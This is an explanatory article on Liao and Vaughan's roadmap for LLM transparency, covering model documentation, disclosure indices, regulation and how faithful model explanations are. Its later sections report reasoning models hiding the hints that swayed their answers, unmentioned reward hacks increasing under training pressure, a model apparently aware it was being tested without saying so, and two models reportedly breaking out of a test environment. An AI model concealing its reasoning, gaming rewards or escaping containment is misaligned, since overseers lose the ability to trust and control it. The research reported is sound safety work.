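# Liao and Vaughan's human-centered roadmap for transparency in large language models

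## What did Liao and Vaughan propose, and why?

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2024), by Q. Vera Liao and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, covers what people should be able to understand about large language models and how researchers might help them understand it. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. People can then use it for tasks it wasn't specifically programmed to do, such as answering questions or writing code. Liao and Vaughan posted a first version of the paper in June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and revised it that August. The Harvard Data Science Review published it in May 2024 in a special issue on generative AI, for which David Leslie and Xiao-Li Meng wrote the editorial, *Future Shock* (2024).

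Liao and Vaughan both worked at Microsoft Research. Liao trained in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and make sense of computers, and was a principal researcher at Microsoft's Montréal laboratory before moving to the University of Michigan. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who works in the New York laboratory, had a background in machine learning theory and algorithmic economics, and co-chaired the transparency working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory body on AI ethics. Microsoft was then adding LLMs to its products, including a search engine, so they could closely observe the problem they were writing about.

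The paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiment. Liao and Vaughan review earlier work, a fair amount of it their own, ask how far it applies to LLMs, and list open questions where they cannot tell. Much of that work concerned smaller models with one narrow job, such as guessing a person's income from a few facts, so its relevance to LLMs is a hypothesis, and they mostly treat it as one. They are firmer in saying that transparency is "largely missing from the current discourse around LLMs", which is the gap they want to fill.

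### A definition that depends on the reader

Liao and Wortman Vaughan consider a system transparent when its stakeholders can form an appropriate understanding of what it can and cannot do, how it works, and how to use or control its output. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by a model or product. Because this definition depends on what people understand rather than how much a company publishes, a one-line warning in the right place might meet it where a thousand pages of documentation could fail. How much understanding is appropriate depends on the situation, and someone who asks a chatbot for a silly poem needs to know very little about it.

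Scholars also use the word "transparency" in other senses. Relational transparency is a quality of the relationship between an organization that discloses information and a public that may or may not have reason to believe it. Social transparency means letting people see how others around them have used a system and what happened as a result. The roadmap concentrates on informational transparency, which concerns what information makers should disclose about a model or system so that people understand it appropriately. Researchers can work on that question with documents, interfaces and user studies. This focus makes questions of power peripheral, and Liao and Vaughan have to bring them back in later.

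They also distinguish functional understanding, which is knowing what a system can and cannot do, from mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how it produces its outputs. A lawyer who has learned that a chatbot sometimes invents court cases has some functional understanding, and that may be enough to keep the lawyer out of trouble. Knowing that this happens because the model generates plausible text without necessarily looking anything up is mechanistic understanding. An engineer who wants to fix the fault will need much more of it than the lawyer does.

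### Three levels in one search engine

Much confusion about LLMs comes from saying "the model" when the phrase could refer to several things. The roadmap separates three levels, all of which can be seen in a search engine that writes its answers in sentences.

The lowest layer is the base model, the network after its initial training on text. It continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor search assistant. Developers turn it into an adapted model by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples or on people's ratings of its answers) or by prompting (adding written instructions to each request). The public sees the LLM-infused application, which takes a query, runs an ordinary web search, passes the results to the adapted model, and displays the answer with links.

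Test results for a base model and some account of its training data can help a developer choosing a model for this search engine imagine what it could do in the product. But performance can shift dramatically once the developer adapts the model, and tests of the base or the adapted model may be a poor guide to how people will react to it in a working search engine.

The person typing a query, by contrast, probably doesn't know that there are levels. This person needs some sense of which questions the engine handles well, whether this particular answer is likely to be right, and which web pages support it. A score on a language benchmark doesn't help with any of that. Liao and Wortman Vaughan point out that researchers have to study people using the whole application to find out whether the engine is valuable to its users, since no test of the model in isolation can show it.

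The results may also describe a public figure, such as a mayor whom the engine falsely says was convicted of a crime. The mayor may never have used the product. It would help the mayor to know what the engine tells other people, whether the false claim came from a web page or from the model, and who can correct it. Most technical work on transparency was meant for developers, or at best for users. The mayor's case is the hard one for the roadmap because the information is of little use unless somebody is obliged to act on it.

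### Seven obstacles

Some of this would be true of any software, but Liao and Vaughan name seven features of LLMs and their surroundings that make transparency harder than it was for earlier AI systems.

The first difficulty is that an LLM's capabilities are hard to predict. Even the range of its inputs and outputs is hard to state, whereas a spam filter has a defined input and output, and its maker can report how often it errs. Small changes in wording can alter an LLM's answer, and the same request can give different answers on different occasions. Providers often fall back on lists of intended uses or sample conversations, which can mislead because whoever picks the samples shapes the impression. The second difficulty is the architecture, since the networks are too large to inspect part by part and their training data is too vast and mixed to describe in full. The third is that LLMs are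 used in complex applications. If an LLM buys something through a plug-in to a shopping service, explaining the purchase means explaining the LLM, the service (what was in stock, at what price) and how the LLM came to send that request to the service.

These three obstacles are technical. Proprietary technology is harder to classify. It has technical effects, because some explanation methods require access to a model's internals or training data, which outsiders lack when they can reach the model only through a company's servers. But its cause is commercial, since nothing in the design of a neural network requires its owner to keep the training data secret. Better methods would not remove this obstacle, though they might in time reduce the other three.

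The remaining obstacles are human and organizational. LLMs have a wider and more varied set of stakeholders than earlier models, including people with no technical training who adapt a model by writing prompts. Liao and Vaughan found little or no research on what these people need to know, or on how they should tell others about their changes. Public perception of LLMs was also changing quickly and was often wrong. Microsoft's *Advancing transparency*, a company overview of this and related research, cites the lawyer who unwittingly filed a brief with citations that an AI system had made up. Fluent, humanlike language, marketing and press coverage all encourage such mistakes.

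Finally, Liao and Vaughan point to the pressure to ship fast and at scale. They cite an April 2023 New York Times report whose headline described Microsoft and Google as choosing speed over caution, which is a frank choice for two Microsoft employees. This pressure affects everything else in the roadmap, because finding out what different people need to know takes time, and a company in a race has a reason to skip that work.

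### Six lessons from research on people and computers

Liao and Wortman Vaughan respond to these obstacles with what human-computer interaction researchers had already learned about transparency. They draw six lessons from this work and pair each with an open question.

Liao and Vaughan start from people's goals, because people usually want an explanation so that they can do something with it. They borrow a list of such goals from Harini Suresh and colleagues, which includes improving a model, complying with regulation, acting on an output, justifying that action afterward and contesting a decision. If transparency serves a goal, then it should be evaluated by whether people reach that goal. This is a stricter standard than whether they liked what they saw. In one of Vaughan's earlier studies, tools for interpreting models gave data scientists too much confidence in the models they were supposed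 to be debugging. It is still an open question which new goals LLMs bring, but Liao and Vaughan suggest some possibilities, such as coming up with ideas, writing better prompts, adapting a model and discovering its risky behavior.

Liao and Vaughan's second lesson is that transparency should produce appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches how much a system deserves, whereas companies have tended to present transparency as a way to build trust. They worry most about overreliance, when people accept a system's output although it is wrong, but underreliance, when people reject output that is right, is also a loss. Several experiments had found that explanations can increase overreliance, so extra information does not guarantee better judgment. Which approaches would support appropriate trust in LLMs remains open. One difficulty is that a person may trust the base model, the application,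 the brand or one particular function, and these may deserve different levels of trust. For example, an LLM can be a powerful piece of technology and still be unreliable for a particular task. Judging whether someone's trust is appropriate also requires measuring how trustworthy the system is, and how to do that for LLMs was unsettled.

Transparency also needs to be paired with control. Earlier studies found that people became frustrated when they could see what an algorithm was doing but could not change it. Control also works badly when people don't understand the system. The field of interactive machine learning had long treated transparency and control as one design problem, asking both what a system should show its users and what kinds of feedback they should be able to give. In 2023, many researchers were working on controlling LLMs and making them safe, but Liao and Vaughan saw less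 attention to what transparency could contribute to that work. They ask how transparency might lead to better means of control, particularly ones that let a wider group of stakeholders steer a model's behavior.

The fourth lesson concerns mental models. A mental model is a person's own picture of what a system does and how it works, based on experience and hearsay. Most mental models are neither accurate nor complete. Donald Norman, whose work Liao and Vaughan draw on, observed that people tend to have unstable mental models, confuse separate parts of a system and favor simple rules. They also resist correcting their models, even when they know of evidence against them. People therefore add new information about an LLM to the picture they already have, so a good disclosure should concentrate on what that picture gets wrong. Liao and Vaughan ask how researchers can find out what people's mental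 models of LLMs are, and how to improve them. The three levels make this harder because someone who gets a bad answer from the search engine cannot easily tell whether the base model, the adaptation or the web search was at fault. Even after repeated use, they may draw the wrong conclusion about how the system works.

The way information is presented affects what people do with it. Developers can present the same fact as a number, a picture or a sentence, and with more or less precision. A person explaining a decision gathers reasons and then picks the ones that suit the listener, but most technical methods only gather reasons. LLMs can put information into ordinary conversation, so a chatbot can hedge or decline to answer where an older system would have displayed a percentage. But if developers trained the hedging into the adapted model, it is hard to control precisely and hard to interpret.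 "I'm not certain" may reflect the chance of error, or it may only be a matter of style. It is still an open question how to convey capabilities and limits well during a conversation, and how to get a model to do so reliably.

### Where seeing stops short

The sixth lesson is that transparency has limits, and here Liao and Vaughan draw on critics of transparency as an ideal. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) criticize the reasoning they find behind many calls for openness: observing a system gives people insight into it, the insight gives them knowledge, and the knowledge lets them govern the system and hold it accountable. They describe ten ways in which this reasoning goes wrong.

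Some limits of transparency have to do with understanding. An organization can hide important information by releasing too much, for example by answering a records request with hundreds of reams of printed paper. Even full access may not help. Ananny and Crawford note that when Google's photo application labeled Black people as gorillas, engineers who could see the entire system couldn't say precisely where the problem lay. And if a system keeps changing, even its complete code and training data would show only how it was at one moment.

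Other, more serious failures have to do with power. Exposure works only on those who are vulnerable to shame, and the trade in personal data has so far withstood demands for openness. Disclosure can also push the work of oversight onto individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and decide what to do, as though they were well-informed shoppers in a market. People can see inside a system without understanding it or being able to act on what they see. Ananny and Crawford want people to look across a system, at the connections between its code, its data, its institutions and the people involved, and ask who is answerable for the results.

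Liao and Wortman Vaughan accept the criticism. Their definition of transparency already addresses part of it, because a disclosure that nobody understands does not count. But the definition cannot address the part about power. The mayor in the search results might understand exactly why the engine repeats a false claim of a conviction and still be unable to stop it. They respond that accountability also requires other things, including audits by outsiders and changes in policy and regulation. They leave open when transparency is not enough and what else is needed.

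Here Liao and Vaughan concede the objection more than they rebut it, and they leave much of the work to others. They say that the methods and measures for auditing LLMs are still undecided, as are the channels through which affected people could contest an output. Audits are also open to a version of the same objection, because an auditor's report is one more disclosure, and it doesn't help the mayor unless somebody has the authority and the duty to act on it. The roadmap is more convincing as a guide to what makes information useful than as an account of how to hold companies accountable for what their systems do.

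After setting out these lessons, Liao and Vaughan examine four existing approaches to transparency: model reporting, publishing evaluation results, providing explanations and communicating uncertainty. They also briefly raise a few other topics, including provenance, or how a reader can tell that an AI system wrote a text. One technique that looked promising in 2023 was to slightly raise the probability that a model would use certain randomly selected words or word fragments, leaving a statistical trace that software could detect. Liao and Vaughan thought it was too early to know whether this would work in practice. Another topic is how models change over time. When providers update their base models, the applications that run on them can change too, so a search engine may start to answer differently even though its own developers haven't changed anything. Liao and Vaughan ask for records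 of such changes and for research on how to tell users what the changes mean for them.

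## What should developers publish about a model, and who can use it?

Developers usually describe a model to outsiders in a model card, a structured document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Companies such as Google and Hugging Face adopted the format. A full card lists the model's inputs and outputs, the algorithm and data behind it, its intended uses, ethical considerations and test results. A system card describes a whole system, such as a chatbot with its filters and tools.

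The test results should include a disaggregated evaluation, in which the developer reports scores separately for different groups of people or different conditions. Suppose a search engine gets 90% of 1,000 test questions right. If 900 of the questions were in English and 100 in Swahili, it could have got 95% of the English ones right but only 45% of the Swahili ones, and a Swahili speaker couldn't tell this from the overall score. Developers can also report scores for combinations, such as medical questions in Swahili, where a bad score may reveal unfair treatment or a use to avoid.

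Model cards are hard to write well, even for small models. Liao and Wortman Vaughan report from earlier research with colleagues that people who had to document a dataset didn't know how much detail to give or who would read the documentation, and some weren't sure what counted as a dataset. The standard documents can also be too technical and too long for designers and analysts without training in machine learning.

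### Fields that are hard to fill in

Even the simplest fields in a model's documentation are hard to fill in usefully for an LLM. An LLM can take in and produce almost any text, so an honest entry under "inputs and outputs" conveys very little. "Intended use" is no easier to fill in when the developer sells the model as general-purpose. A hospital can't tell from an entry such as "summarization" whether the model can safely summarize its discharge notes.

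Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, ran into the same problem when scoring AI companies' disclosures. In earlier editions, companies got credit for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". For the 2025 edition, they asked instead which capabilities the developer specifically trained the model for after its initial training. This is a better question because the developer knows the answer, whereas nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Seven of the 13 companies answered it.

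Liao and Wortman Vaughan propose several improvements to model reports, including more detail about training data. The full dataset is too large to describe, but a developer could summarize its most important characteristics. Some of the data used to adapt a model comes from the product's own users, who should know what the company does with their conversations.

They also want developers to report alignment training, which makes a model more usable or less harmful. Developers may train the model on people's ratings or have it criticize its own answers according to written rules. These choices affect what the model refuses to do and how it handles contested subjects, so the public and regulators have reason to examine them. Most companies in the 2025 index disclosed something about this. On average, companies earned 67% of the available points for publishing their policies on model behavior,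 compared with 15% for disclosing basic properties of their training data, such as its size and languages.

Developers can choose example prompts that make a model look good, so Liao and Vaughan ask who should select the examples and how, but they don't settle on an answer. Drawing prompts at random from real use would be one fair method, though it would raise privacy problems.

Liao and Vaughan's most ambitious proposal is to let readers test the model on their own inputs. Liao had earlier found that designers couldn't tell from static documentation how a model would behave in their own setting, and no author can foresee every setting. An interactive report could let the hospital upload sample notes, sort them by length or medical specialty, and see where the summaries go wrong. Such systematic testing would be more useful than typing a few questions into a chatbot, which doesn't show how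 often it fails. But readers would need suitable test material and some way of recognizing a bad answer.

### What a test score is for

Before LLMs, most language systems did one task, and researchers often scored them by comparing their output with a reference text. Even then, this method could be unreliable. Some summarization tests treated the "highlights" printed with news articles as the correct summaries, mainly because they were available. Human raters could judge more aspects of quality, but they cost more, and different studies asked them different questions.

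In 2023, researchers were responding to the wider range of LLMs with very large collections of tests. BIG-bench contained more than 200 tasks from over 400 researchers. HELM, or Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, organized its tests into scenarios, such as answering questions about English news, so that readers could compare models on each one. Liao and Wortman Vaughan object to such evaluations by asking whom they are for, and for what purpose. Newer benchmarks have since replaced both, but the objection applies to them too. A researcher tracking progress may want one number across hundreds of tasks, but a developer deciding whether to build the hospital tool needs results on medical notes and may learn nothing useful from the average.

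Which information is useful also depends on whether someone is assessing the base model, an adapted model or an application. An auditor checking whether a finished search engine meets a legal standard may have no use for tests of the base model, since the engine's developer has adapted the model and added other software around it.

Tests of risk depend on context too. Liao and Vaughan cite a taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that covers six areas of risk, including discrimination, leaks of private information, and environmental and economic harm. A general list like this can miss risks that matter in a particular product, and measuring some risks means little without knowing who might be hurt. Liao and Vaughan therefore favor working with the people an application affects to test specific suspicions about it. They also call for shared standards in red teaming, in which testers deliberately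 try to make a model misbehave. In 2023, few developers had published accounts of how they did this.

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if its questions are also in the training data, a problem called contamination. The model may then answer from memory. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers gather much of their data from the web, where many tests are available. Outsiders can't easily check for contamination because they don't have the training data, so companies that keep it secret make their own published test results harder to trust.

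A test may also not measure what its name suggests. Liao and Vaughan raised this concern about giving LLMs human exams such as the bar exam. A pass tells us something about a person because we know roughly what else people who pass can do, and the same inference may fail for a model. Vaughan returned to the subject in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), written with a group led by Hanna Wallach. The paper borrows a framework from the social sciences, which have long measured things that nobody can observe directly. It separates a broad concept, such as reasoning, from a precise definition of it, from the test built on that definition, and from the scores. If a benchmark's makers go straight from the broad concept to the test, nobody can say whether a high score is evidence of reasoning. The framework makes the roadmap's question about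 purpose more precise, since a definition of reasoning that suits a researcher may be wrong for the hospital.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic check on what companies publish. Foundation models are large models that others can build products on, including LLMs and some image generators. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that went into each company's main model, the model itself, and its use after release. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

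The average final score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Twelve companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so readers had to trust that none of these results were affected by contamination.

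The average in 2024 was 58, but the two years aren't directly comparable, even though headlines about the index understandably focused on the fall. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. The companies changed too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined in 2025, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's website for the project, gives DeepSeek a score of 32 and Alibaba 26. Without the four new companies, the average would have been about 49.

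But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the higher-scoring companies, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. Fourteen prepared reports for the 2024 edition, but only seven of the 23 that the researchers approached did so for 2025. Microsoft, where Liao and Vaughan wrote the roadmap, was among those that declined to prepare one. The 2025 edition came out that December, and no newer edition had appeared by early December 2026.

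The index also helps to separate two explanations for developers' silence that Liao and Vaughan discuss together: LLMs are hard to describe, and companies have reasons to keep secrets. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, which includes its size and architecture, even though a developer knows how large its own model is. IBM earned every point available for data, computing power and other resources, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose this information. But IBM's model was small and cost an estimated $10 million to build, so the company may have had less to protect than one at the frontier.

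Releasing a model for download doesn't make it transparent either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable downloadable models and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

### Who gets anything out of it

The roadmap is concerned with whether people understand disclosures, which an index of disclosures cannot measure. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, a survey of 400 people conducted between October 2025 and April 2026. The respondents were end-users, who had to use generative AI in their primary role; builders, who made AI models or products; and policymakers, who worked on AI regulation or advised on it.

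| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 250 | 94 | 56 |
| Say current practice meets their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Average gap between importance and availability, main text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| The same gap in the notes to a figure | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |

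Smith and colleagues calculated the gap by putting the importance of each of 13 transparency features on a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracting the percentage of respondents who said their AI tool had it. The paper gives slightly different averages in two places, but end-users have by far the largest gap in both.

These figures show whether respondents thought a feature was available. An end-user may say that a tool has no public documentation even though its maker has published a long system card. Under the roadmap, that hardly excuses the company, because users learn nothing from a document they can't find. A clear link and a readable summary might help them more than another hundred pages. The calculation also leaves out people who answered "I don't know", and 121 of the 400 respondents couldn't say whether independent audits were available for the tool they used. The gaps for features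 like this are therefore less certain than the gaps for features people see on the screen.

The groups wanted surprisingly similar things. All three cared most about accurate output and the protection of their personal data, and rated sources and privacy information highly. Builders were more interested than end-users in how a system works, for example, and policymakers in knowing that AI produced a text, but the groups differed much more in what they thought they were getting.

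This agreement qualifies the roadmap's emphasis on stakeholders' differing needs. If most people share a few basic wishes, developers could start with those before designing a separate report for every audience. But the agreement may partly result from the questions. Respondents chose from short lists of broad goals, and every group rated nearly every feature as important, so differences between groups would be hard to detect. When Smith and colleagues described particular situations, preferences changed. Only 12% of end-users put usage limits among their three most useful features for a low-stakes question, but 44% did for a health question. Builders who had to choose between models became more interested in audits, test results and other information about governance. The information people need therefore seems to depend more on their task than on their job title, which fits the roadmap's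 advice to start with people's goals.

The survey also has no group for people who are affected by AI without using it, such as the mayor whom a search engine falsely described.

### Can regulation overcome secrecy?

Liao and Wortman Vaughan suspected that companies would not reveal their secrets without regulation. IBM's score is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. The index's top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that pressure from customers can also lead companies to disclose information. But such pressure has done little to make the best-known developers reveal their training data, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest.

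The European Union has gone furthest in requiring disclosure. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of models with such risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

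These recipients get different information. Under the law, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, the record of a model's training, testing and evaluation goes to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, when the office asks for it. The public gets the training-data summary, for which the Commission has issued a template (2025). Giving different audiences different documents is close to what the roadmap recommends. It also means that a company can comply with the Act while most of its users learn little.

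The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now examine models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. The 2025 index can't show any effect of the law because it assessed models chosen in May of that year, before the duties applied.

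Early signs are mixed. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) describes new channels for the public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers to complain to the Commission. The mayor could use the public channel, but would have to allege a breach of the Act, and a false search result may not be one. Gao also reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the Hugging Face platform from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

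The Act's separate transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026, require chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI. Smith and colleagues think "disclosure" would be a better name for such rules. About a third of the policymakers in their survey prioritized knowing that AI was involved, compared with 13% to 15% of the end-users and builders.

*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to companies' safety policies, notes that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of their assessments of those risks,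 including how much outside evaluators took part. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act mainly addresses catastrophic risks, so it offers little to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's answer about a medicine is reliable.

At the federal level, the US government has relied mostly on companies' promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have outside experts test their models before release and would protect the models from theft. Sixteen companies eventually signed, but 11 of them had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they were protecting their models from theft, according to research that Wan and colleagues cite. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed such measures, partly because the index prompted some of them to. Outside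 scrutiny can therefore lead companies to disclose some information without a law, but they are free to decline it, as Microsoft did with the index.

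## Do a language model's explanations show how it reached its answer, and do they help?

Documentation and test scores describe a model as a whole, but someone who receives an answer often wants to know why the model gave it. Liao and Wortman Vaughan say an explanation should be reasonably faithful to the process that produced the output, understandable to the person who receives it, and useful for what that person wants to do.

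An explanation can be perfectly faithful to how a network reached its answer and still be impossible to read, as a printout of every calculation inside the network would be. A chatbot's stated reason for its answer is usually easy to read, so the doubts are about whether it is faithful and useful.

### Why older methods transfer poorly

Before LLMs, researchers either built models simple enough to read, such as decision trees, or explained complex models after the fact. For a spam filter, for example, feature attribution scores each word in an email by how much it contributed to the filter's decision. Some versions calculate the scores from the filter's internals. LIME, a well-known alternative, doesn't need access to them. It removes words from the email, records how the decision changes, and fits a simple "surrogate" model that imitates the filter on similar emails. SHAP also scores each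 word, based on how much the decision changes when that word is added to different combinations of the others. Other methods identify the training examples that most influenced the decision.

A spam filter produces a single number, so it is clear what a surrogate has to imitate. An LLM that summarizes a hospital's discharge note produces a paragraph that it could have worded in many ways. A score for every word in the note would hardly explain why the summary combined two facts and left out a third. The amount of computation is also a problem. Ten words have 1,024 possible combinations, and each additional word doubles that number, so SHAP can sample only a tiny fraction of them for a long prompt. Company secrecy also prevents outsiders from using some methods.

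Even access to a model's internals doesn't settle how it reached its answer. Most LLMs have an attention mechanism, which gives different weights to different parts of the text as the model processes it. Researchers have long disputed whether these weights show which parts mattered to the answer. Liao and Vaughan also raise the possibility that an LLM uses different internal processes for different tasks. If so, an explanation of how it translates may reveal nothing about how it does arithmetic.

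### The doctor and the teacher

An LLM's explanation of its answer may not show how it reached that answer, because developers train LLMs to produce plausible text. This limits what people can learn by asking a model why it gave an answer, even though asking seems easier than other methods. Liao and Wortman Vaughan illustrate the problem with an example that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues obtained from an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

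Bubeck and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate "The doctor is here" into Portuguese, which has masculine and feminine words for many professions. GPT-4 chose the masculine "O médico está aqui". Asked why, it said that the English sentence didn't specify a gender and that the default form in Portuguese is usually masculine. They then asked which professions have a feminine default, and GPT-4 listed nurse, teacher, secretary and actress. By that account, it should use the feminine form for "The teacher is here", but in a new session it chose the masculine "O professor está aqui" and explained that the default is usually masculine.

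Each reply sounds reasonable by itself, but the explanation from the first session wrongly predicts the translation in the second. Bubeck and colleagues call this a lack of process consistency. The list of professions suggests that GPT-4 may instead have learned to associate certain jobs with men or women, but this one example can't establish that or show how often such contradictions occur. Bubeck and colleagues also warned that later versions of GPT-4 might answer differently.

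When Liao and Vaughan asked ChatGPT "why" questions, it often gave a justification that had little to do with its internal process, such as the purpose its recommendation would serve. Such a justification can be valuable, because someone whom a chatbot advises to do a stretching exercise may mainly want to know what the exercise does for their back. But they would be misled if they took it as a record of how the model chose the exercise.

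### How faithful is faithful enough?

Researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness, so they usually look for contradictions. An explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that behave identically, or if its explanations change when the input and output barely change. It also fails if an explanation implies that the model will respond to a new input in one way and the model responds in another, as GPT-4 did in the teacher example.

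Tests like these can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but they can't prove that one is faithful. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, whose work on faithfulness the roadmap draws on, consider trying to disprove explanations in this way unproductive. An explanation that approximates a complex model always loses some information, so a persistent tester will eventually find a case where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg want evaluation methods that let researchers say when an explanation is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". Liao and Wortman Vaughan agree, and suggest studying the ways explanations depart from the model's real process and how each affects the people who rely on them. For example, an engineer debugging a model needs a more faithful explanation than someone asking a chatbot for dinner ideas.

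This is a better question, but "sufficiently" still requires a scale. A researcher can get one by studying a single influence that they control.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tests whether a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that it writes before or with its answer, shows what influenced that answer. Young tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. For example, one hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted option, Young checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

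The models switched in 10,276 cases. Young used another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, as the main judge, and it classified the models as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. Models acknowledged the hint most often (79.4%) when it was the stolen answer key, and least often (35.5%) when the prompt claimed that they had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation.

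These numbers depend heavily on the judge. Young's second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the texts without a match to a panel of three LLMs, gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 82.6%. For the Stanford professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the main judge, among the lowest of any hint, and 97.3% with the second method, the highest. This is probably because the phrase search counted any mention of the professor as acknowledgment, while the main judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A chain of thought can mention the professor, appear to work out the answer independently and still arrive at the professor's option.

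The measured rate also depends on the experiment. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, whereas Young's figure for the same model is 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Even a perfect judge would detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought that acknowledges the hint may still misrepresent the rest of how the model reached its answer.

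Many people who use a chatbot read only its final answer. Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for keywords and found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognized. The answers may also have omitted the hint because the prompts called for a single option, and a short answer leaves little room to explain how it was reached. In either case, someone who reads only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

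Suppose that a model has an acknowledgment rate of 70% and that a leaked answer key influences it in 20 of a developer's tests. If the omissions are random, the developer will almost certainly see the key mentioned at least once, but someone who reads the reasoning behind only one of those answers has a 30% chance of seeing no mention of it. Young's results suggest that omissions aren't random. Step-3.5-Flash's acknowledgment rate for the supposed earlier conversation was only 13.9%, so even a developer who read many of its chains of thought could underestimate that influence.

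Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason for Anthropic's growing interest in methods that inspect a model's internal activity.

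One such method turns that activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of an LLM to describe a set of the model's internal numbers in ordinary language, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Researchers can measure how good the reconstruction is, and if it is good, the description must have captured much of the information. However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases in which the model seemed to believe that it was being tested but didn't mention it. They corroborated these findings with other methods.

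### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can be completely faithful and still do harm. Besides the study in which interpretability tools made data scientists overconfident, Liao and Wortman Vaughan cite an earlier experiment with a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. The formula was the model itself, so showing it to people was a completely faithful explanation. But people who could see it were worse at detecting and correcting the model's mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in. In another of their studies, explanations limited to the reasons a person was likely to care about were easier to process and helped people notice errors.

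In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of explanation that chatbots give by default. They counted any supporting details for an answer as an explanation, whether or not those details matched the model's internal process. The experiment therefore tested whether explanations are useful, but not whether they are faithful to that process.

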